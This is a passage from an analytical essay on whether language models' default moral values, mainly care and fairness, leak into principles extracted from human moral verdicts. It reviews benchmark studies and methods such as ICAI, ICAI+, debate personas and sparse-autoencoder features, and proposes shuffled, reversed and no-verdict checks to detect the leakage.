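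*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' judgments of 116 short moral scenarios with earlier judgments from a nationally representative sample of Americans. Most models put more weight on care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than the Americans did. Each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers, so better models may not correct the skew.

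Newer models mostly show the same preferences. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports questionnaire scores, on a scale of 0 to 5, for models not playing a character. GPT-4.1 scored 4.25 on harm and 4.55 on fairness, but no more than 1.60 on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.50 and 3.83, and about 2 on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, scoring 2.00 on harm, loyalty and authority. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the usual pattern in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Fine-tuning the models on insecure computer code raised the lower scores in most of them and made the pattern less distinct, so further training can change these defaults even when it is unrelated to morality.

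### Do the defaults hold outside questionnaires?

Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model will handle a case. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers still disagree about whether such tests capture meaningful patterns in models or only mimicry of human text, and that small changes to a prompt can alter the results. In Lee and colleagues' own check on question order, harm scored above the average of the five values in both the original and a random order, but fairness scored below average in the original order and slightly above it in the random one.

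Models also seem to favour fairness less consistently when they have to choose between actions. In Chiu, Jiang and Choi's *DailyDilemmas* (2024), six models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4. The models favoured care over loyalty. They differed on fairness, which Llama-3-70B favoured by 7.5 per cent and Claude 3 Haiku sacrificed by 1.4 per cent. They differed more on truthfulness, which GPT-4-turbo favoured by 9.4 per cent and Mixtral-8x7B sacrificed by 9.7 per cent.

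The models' preference for autonomy also varies with the test. It was the value they favoured most on Reddit dilemmas, but when it conflicted with justice or honesty in *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini chose the other value about 70 per cent of the time. When the prompt specified the opposite priority, GPT-5-mini mostly followed it, though less reliably in Hindi than in the other four languages.

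*MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics questions with different constitutions in their prompts. Scores for beneficence, the duty to do patients good, started high and hardly changed, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. Beneficence scores may have been stable only because they had little room to rise, but the result fits a broader pattern in which concern for people's welfare is the most dependable moral default. An extractor with that default would be most likely to leak some version of "avoid harm" or "care for others" into the principles it extracts.

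### A value stated outright or shown by examples

*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) reports the closest available test of whether models can learn a value from verdicts. Two models wrote 1,730 dilemmas for it, each with two actions that follow different values. The pairs were truth and loyalty, the individual and the community, the short term and the long term, and justice and mercy. In one dilemma, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife. She can urge him to confess, which follows truth, or keep his secret, which follows loyalty.

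Twenty models chose between the actions in each dilemma. Among the more consistent models, and on dilemmas where a model made the same choice under four differently worded prompts, models chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, the long term over the short term 84 per cent, and the community over the individual 72 per cent. The result for justice and mercy is unclear because the paper reports 68 per cent once as a preference for mercy and once as a preference for justice.

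Yuan and colleagues then tried to make each model reverse its choices. Some prompts stated that the other value was more important. Others gave one, five or ten example dilemmas in which somebody had acted in line with the other value, and told the model to be consistent with them. The table shows the share of choices that models reversed.

| Model | Value stated outright | One example | Best result with several examples |
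|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% | 13.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.8% | 11.7% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 76.0% | not reported in the text | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 19.5% | 40.0% |

Even the best model kept its original choice more than half the time when it had to infer the value from examples. Two other large models, Qwen2-72B and Yi-1.5-34B, did worse, with best results of 28.3 per cent and 17.4 per cent. Models followed a stated value much more easily, and the small Mistral-7B did best, at 85.4 per cent.

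By the earlier formula, this is a poor result. If one example in ten were careless and the model gave the evidence full weight, five examples that separated the two values would overturn prior odds of up to 59,000 to 1. At a fifth of that weight, they would still overturn prior odds of nearly 9 to 1.

However, the examples may not have distinguished between the values, because they gave the action somebody took but not the one they rejected. A woman who urges her brother to confess could be acting from honesty, loyalty to her sister-in-law or concern for the marriage. Knowing that the alternative was to keep his secret helps a reader narrow this down. ICAI's extractor has more information because it receives both the chosen and the rejected text.

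Doubling the number of examples from five to ten barely helped GPT-4o, which rose from 39.3 to 40.0 per cent, and Qwen2-72B fell from 28.3 to 18.7. The models probably often failed to identify what the examples had in common. If they had identified the value and only needed more evidence to act on it, ten examples should have worked clearly better than five. More verdicts of the same kind would not fix this problem in an extractor either.

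Prompts could sometimes override even a strong default. When the prompt stated a value, models followed it almost perfectly in dilemmas between truth and loyalty, where their default was strongest, but only about 60 per cent of the time in dilemmas between the individual and the community. Faulty labels may explain part of the difference. In one printed example of an individual-community dilemma, a conservationist can report illegal logging or protect the jobs that depend on it, and reporting is labelled as the choice for "the individual". A model told to put the individual first could easily miss that this meant reporting the loggers.

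These are 2024 models, and current ones may infer values better. The task was also easier than extraction in one way, since a model had to act on the value but not name it.

### The missing test on moral verdicts

Researchers could test for this leakage directly by having a model extract principles from people's moral verdicts, then checking whether those principles include generic values that the verdicts don't support. Nobody seems to have published such a test on verdicts from "Am I the Asshole" or from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare.

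The closest work, *Morality is Contextual* (2025), introduces a system called COMETH. It starts with 300 scenarios about killing, deceiving or breaking the law, in which 101 people blamed the act, supported it or stayed neutral. COMETH groups scenarios that drew similar verdicts. A language model then proposes short yes-or-no features that might explain the groups, and a statistical model learns from the human verdicts how much each feature counts. COMETH matched the majority verdict about 60 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as a language model prompted directly for the verdict.

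COMETH's design should limit leakage. The features must be non-evaluative, which rules out a phrase like "avoid harm", and human verdicts set their weights. But the language model still proposes the features, as ICAI's extractor proposes principles. The reported gain is in prediction, which doesn't show whether different verdicts would have produced different features.

### Do the defaults deserve moral weight?

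One could welcome some leakage. When several principles fit the same verdicts, a concern for harm and fairness seems a better tie-breaker than chance.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges choose between theories of the law in two steps. They first set aside theories that don't fit past decisions, then pick the remaining theory that shows the law in its best moral light. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this account with Constitutional AI and applies it to training AI systems. The account could also describe how a language model extracts principles from human verdicts, in which case the model may report whichever of the fitting principles is morally best.

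There is some evidence that models' moral judgment is good. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated a model's moral advice as comparable to professional ethicists' advice, or better. However, such ratings measure how good advice sounds, and models write persuasively. Lee and colleagues say developers plausibly intended models to give steady answers about harm and fairness. A model that gave harm less weight when playing a poorer character, or a woman, would be closer to discriminating than to representing anyone. They find steady answers harder to defend for values such as tradition, authority and loyalty, on which human populations differ.

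The main objection to a model's default values leaking into an extracted list of principles is that the list is meant to describe particular people. The Commonsense Norm Bank is a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), its creators released it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard to follow. A principle extracted from it could be admirable and still describe the participants inaccurately.

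Dworkin's account gives the defaults less support than it first seems to. Fit comes before moral merit, so a verdict condemning Gita, whose broken promise hurt nobody, would rule out "avoid harm" before the principles were compared on merit. Merit matters only when principles fit the verdicts equally well. A judge then has to choose between them, because the parties need a ruling, and gives reasons that others can contest, but someone describing a group of raters can report that their verdicts support both principles.

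Even if a model's default values often predict people's verdicts well, the errors fall on the people whose values differ from those defaults. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) warns that models may amplify some values and suppress others, which would suit some users better than others. If developers trained new models on principles containing leaked defaults, they would reinforce the old models' values while believing they were following the public's.

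Moral merit matters when developers decide which principles an AI system should follow. Raters can be cruel or prejudiced, and a developer may have good reason to reject a principle they hold. But the developer can only make that decision openly if the extracted list includes the principle. If the extractor replaces a prejudiced principle with "treat everyone fairly", the developer can't tell from the list that the raters were prejudiced or that there is a decision to make.

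## Checking for leakage and reducing it

Researchers can check whether an extracted principle came from the human verdicts or from the model by repeating the extraction with altered verdicts. Two teams have done parts of this check. Findeis and colleagues reversed verdicts and also had a model write principles without seeing any verdicts. Liu, Yu and He found that principles written without examples were about as accurate as those written with them. Both teams mainly measured how well the principles predicted verdicts. Counting how often each principle appears with the original and altered verdicts would show which principles depend on the verdicts, but nobody seems to have done this for moral verdicts.

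### Four versions of one extraction

Suppose a researcher has 200 stories in which somebody keeps or breaks a promise, and raters condemned about half of the acts. An extractor reads the stories and writes a list of five principles. The researcher runs it 20 times in each of four conditions:

- **Real verdicts.** Each story has the verdict the raters gave.
- **Shuffled verdicts.** The researcher deals the same verdicts out to the stories at random, with a new shuffle for every run. The stories and the number of condemnations stay the same, but the verdicts no longer depend on what happened.
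- **Reversed verdicts.** Every condemned act becomes an approved one, and every approved act becomes a condemned one.
- **No verdicts.** The extractor reads only the stories and guesses which principles the raters followed.

The counts below are invented.

| Principle | Real | Shuffled | Reversed | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid harm" | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| "Keep promises" | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

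"Avoid harm" appears nearly as often when the verdicts are random or missing, so the raters had almost no influence on its place on the list. If the verdicts made no difference, chance would still produce a lead of 18 to 17 or larger half the time. The reversed runs are the strongest evidence, because the extractor still reported "avoid harm" in 16 of 20 runs even though those verdicts mostly contradicted it.

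The extractor listed "Keep promises" in 12 of the 20 runs with real verdicts, but in only one run without them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 4,600 tries, so the extractor evidently learned this principle from the data. It still missed the principle in eight of the real runs, so a researcher who ran the extraction only once could easily have got a list without it.

Twenty runs can detect only large differences, because even a gap of 18 to 14 would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

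The reversed runs can also show whether an extractor underreports a principle. If it reported "keep promises" 12 times from the real verdicts, it should report something like "break promises" about as often from the reversed ones. If it did so only twice, it would probably be omitting an unflattering principle that the verdicts support.

### Details that can spoil the check

Shuffling works only if the verdicts vary. The raters condemned the act in all six of the original promise stories, so shuffling their verdicts would change nothing. For pairs of chatbot answers, the researcher can toss a coin to decide which answer in each pair counts as preferred.

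A principle that still appears after shuffling may come from the stories rather than the model's default values. If most of the stories contain an injury, any reader might guess that harm matters. Running the extractor again with only a description of the task would help distinguish these two sources.

Comparing the lists also requires deciding whether differently worded principles count as the same, such as "don't hurt others" and "avoid harm". People who don't know which condition a list came from should make these decisions, since a language model might sort ambiguous phrases under its own default values.

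For ICAI, the researcher should count the raw proposals as well as the final list. The testing step can't run without verdicts, and if the verdicts are shuffled, its ranking rule favours broad principles even when every vote is random. A principle that applies to 90 of 100 cases has about a 17 per cent chance of scoring +10 or better by luck, compared with about 0.4 per cent for one that applies to 15. A final list full of broad principles would therefore not prove that the extractor preferred them.

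### A default can also be true

The invented counts show that the extractor would have reported "avoid harm" whatever the raters thought, but the raters could still hold that principle.

To test whether the principle is true, we instead need verdicts on cases where it conflicts with rival principles. Suppose the raters judge ten new stories like Gita's, in which somebody breaks a promise and nobody is hurt. "Avoid harm" describes their verdicts badly if they condemn nine of the stories, but well if they condemn only one, in which case the extractor was right by luck.

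If a principle survives shuffling, the researcher should mark it as unsupported rather than delete it, and keep it on the list until new cases have tested it.

### Rewriting principles that fail

Several published methods might reduce leakage at some stage. Most were designed to produce better predictions or clearer principles, and nobody seems to have tested any of the methods below for leakage.

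ICAI+, the refinement by Clifford and colleagues, changes the proposing stage. It tries each new principle on up to 100 training comparisons and soon discards any that rarely apply or are often wrong. In most runs, it sends principles with 55 to 65 per cent accuracy back to the extractor, along with cases they got right and others they got wrong. The extractor must then write a more precise version of each, for example by adding an exception.

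Refinement raised average accuracy on unseen verdicts from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent for a language-model judge, and from 60.7 to 64.6 per cent for a majority vote of the principles. The majority vote improved in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, and the judge in 12. The two also agreed more often, on 78.4 per cent of verdicts, up from 73.4. Clifford and colleagues infer that the refined principles left less for the judge to fill in. Early filtering accounted for only part of the improvement, because majority votes of rewritten principles did better than votes of principles that had only passed the filter.

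Rewriting shows the extractor evidence against its own proposals, which ordinary ICAI never does. This could correct a default that often fails. But the extractor has to specialise its existing principle, so it may patch the default instead of replacing it. After reading about Gita, it could write "avoid harm, including disrespect to the dead", when a simpler explanation is that the rater cares about promises. One of the printed principles is to prefer accurate instructions unless correctness is "itself the primary focus", and in that case to prioritise accuracy, so the exception makes little sense.

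ICAI+ would also miss the subtle kind of leakage. In the earlier example, raters condemn all 100 broken promises, 95 of which hurt somebody. "Avoid harm" matches their verdict in 95 cases, far above the 65 per cent threshold, so ICAI+ would accept it without rewriting. ICAI+ could also make the leakage worse by discarding principles that apply to fewer than 2 or 4 per cent of cases, depending on the settings, because those may be the only cases where the raters and the model differ.

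### Arguing from several points of view

In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to get a wider range of explanations for each verdict. Language-model personas debate why the rater preferred one text, and the method derives principles from their competing rationales. On two sets of verdicts on creative writing, it predicted preferences better on average than deliberative prompting and other principle-based methods.

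A debate could help raise principles that the extractor almost never proposes. A persona who cares about duty might suggest "keep promises" straight away, even if the model would otherwise suggest it only once in a thousand calls. Later votes could test the principle.

Every persona still comes from a language model with its own default values. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues combined five models with five personas and had them judge one another's answers against a written set of values. Personas accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the resulting scores and models for 21 per cent. Personas can therefore change a great deal, but some of each model's disposition remained. A default that all five models shared would not appear in the 21 per cent, because that figure reflects only differences between models.

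Concern for harm may be one of the harder defaults to remove this way. The 200 invented people in the study by Lee and colleagues varied least in their answers about harm and fairness. A debate among similar characters might produce five differently worded arguments for "avoid harm", which would make the principle look better supported than it is.

Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred the constitutions their method produced. This preference is not evidence against leakage, since a model might well prefer a constitution that matches its own values.

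### Finding the differences before naming them

Another approach doesn't use the language model to search for patterns. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert both answers in a comparison into embeddings and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, which is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few recurring features, here about four out of a possible 32. The training data don't include which answer the rater preferred.

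The researchers use a language model, GPT-5, only after the features exist. It reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model uses it to label 300 other pairs. If these labels don't correlate significantly with the feature's real values, the researchers drop the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

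This method prevents leakage at the proposing step more completely than rewriting or debate does. GPT-5 can't exclude a feature by failing to propose it, and the regression uses the feature's numerical values instead of a model's interpretation of its name. The embeddings come from a trained model, so the search still reflects some learned tendencies. On one dataset, however, a different embedding model led to very similar features.

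Movva and colleagues compared their method with ICAI by taking ten features from each on five datasets and testing which ones predicted the verdicts after controlling for the other features and for length. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs and 28 of ICAI's were statistically significant. ICAI's features tended to be general, such as answering "with creativity and clarity". ICAI also did not detect that Chatbot Arena users strongly disliked refusals and often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal.

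Either an assistant's defaults or ICAI's ranking rule could explain why ICAI reported the pleasant generality and omitted the preference for unsafe answers. In about 16 per cent of comparisons, one answer refused and the other didn't, and this changed the win rate by 31 points. If that means the answer that didn't refuse won about 65 per cent of the time, a principle against refusing would score only about 5 points per 100 verdicts, compared with 13.8 for the principle favouring lengthy answers in the earlier Chatbot Arena calculation. Checking ICAI's raw proposals for the principle about refusals would show whether the extractor failed to write it or the ranking removed it.

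GPT-5's values can still affect the names it gives features. If a feature is strong whenever somebody breaks a promise, but all five examples also contain an injury, GPT-5 might call it "causes harm". That name would pass the check almost as easily as "breaks a promise" if 95 per cent of the broken promises in the other pairs hurt somebody. The ambiguity now arises when features are named instead of when principles are proposed. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed, and the mean correlation across all 32 was only 0.33, so many names fit loosely.

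The features get some support from explanations that raters in one dataset wrote for their choices, which the method never used. GPT-5 judged that 60.4 per cent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the same comparison, compared with 33.3 per cent for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is a better test than accuracy alone, though using a language model to do the matching could reintroduce its own interpretations.

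The method may work less well on moral material. In predicting verdicts, Movva and colleagues' features achieved on average 67 per cent of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, which includes many verdicts about harmful requests. The method also compares pairs of texts, so it would need adapting for verdicts on single acts.

Its early steps could still be useful before anyone collects verdicts, because they show which differences a set of cases contains and therefore which preferences the verdicts could reveal. If harm and broken promises always occur together in the stories, no extractor can separate them, and the researcher should write more stories like Gita's.

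### Voting by a fixed rule

At the applying stage, researchers can replace the language model that reads the whole constitution with a fixed rule for combining votes, such as a majority vote, which has no preferences that could fill gaps in the constitution. With ICAI+ principles, a majority vote was 0.9 percentage points less accurate than a language-model judge, compared with 3.8 before refinement, so accuracy is no longer much of a reason to prefer the judge.

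Even with a fixed rule, a language model's default values can leak into the votes, because the model still decides whether "avoid harm" applies to Farid's embarrassed colleague and which verdict it favours. After refinement, agreement between models on what a principle favoured rose by less than one percentage point, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell slightly. Having people vote on a sample of cases would show where the model interprets a principle differently from the raters.

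The choice of rule also matters. A majority vote can't express the ranking of a rater who always puts promises above harm. A priority vote or a decision tree can, but small trees are bad at counting votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote of *d* principles exactly, where *d* is odd, which comes to 16,384 for 29 principles. With ICAI+ principles, single trees reached 62.3 per cent accuracy and priority votes 62.5 per cent, both about two percentage points below the majority vote. Each rule assumes a particular way that people combine their reasons, but anyone can read that assumption.

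### Collecting reasons along with verdicts

Changing the source data can help where no later step can. If raters explain their verdicts, an extractor can use their reasons to distinguish between principles that fit the verdicts equally well. For example, a rater who condemns Ana because "she gave her word" provides evidence for a principle about keeping promises.

Bell and colleagues built part of their constitution from such reasons, but a language model still rewrote and summarised them. It could turn "she gave her word" into "act responsibly towards others", which no longer mentions the promise. A researcher could detect this by running the four-way check on the reasons too, with each reason attached to somebody else's verdict. Better still, the final list could quote a few of the original reasons under each principle, so readers could judge the paraphrase. Neither precaution helps if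 the reasons the raters gave were not their actual reasons for their verdicts.

### Measuring how much a description keeps

A principle that fits everyone doesn't distinguish one rater from another. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measurement that accounts for this. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values behind them. A second model, trained for the task, uses the profile to predict that person's other ratings.

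The researchers also train a version of the second model that gets no information about the person, and another that sees the original ratings instead of the profile. They measure each version's loss on unseen ratings. Loss is lower when a model gives higher probability to the person's real answers. The share of useful information that the profile keeps is

$$\frac{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{examples}}}$$

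For example, if the loss is 0.90 with no information, 0.70 with the original ratings and 0.76 with the profile, the share is (0.90 − 0.76)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.14/0.20, or 70 per cent.

Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in all four large datasets. Profiles written by smaller Gemma 2 models also improved predictions significantly in three of the four, but not in the one about toxic language. A weak profile may therefore reflect the ability of the model that wrote it as much as the ratings.

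Comparing predictions made with and without a profile helps with leakage, because the model without one has already learned how people in general tend to answer. If the profile writer gave everyone the same text, "avoids harm and values fairness", the text would not improve the predictions and would score zero. The same text could score high on ordinary reconstruction accuracy, because most people object to harm.

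The measurement scores the profile as a whole, so a profile with one informative line about promises and four lines of defaults could still score well. Removing one line at a time and measuring the change in loss would show which lines are informative. But a value that all the raters share would also score zero, so this method can't distinguish it from a leaked one.

Of the four large datasets, ValuePrism is the closest to the verdicts discussed here because it consists of moral judgments. Its "raters" appear to be written values rather than people, since Sorensen and colleagues describe each one as having a known true profile. The result suggests that a language model can often infer a value from judgments that follow it consistently. Real people are less consistent, and there is no known true profile of a real person to check an inferred one against.
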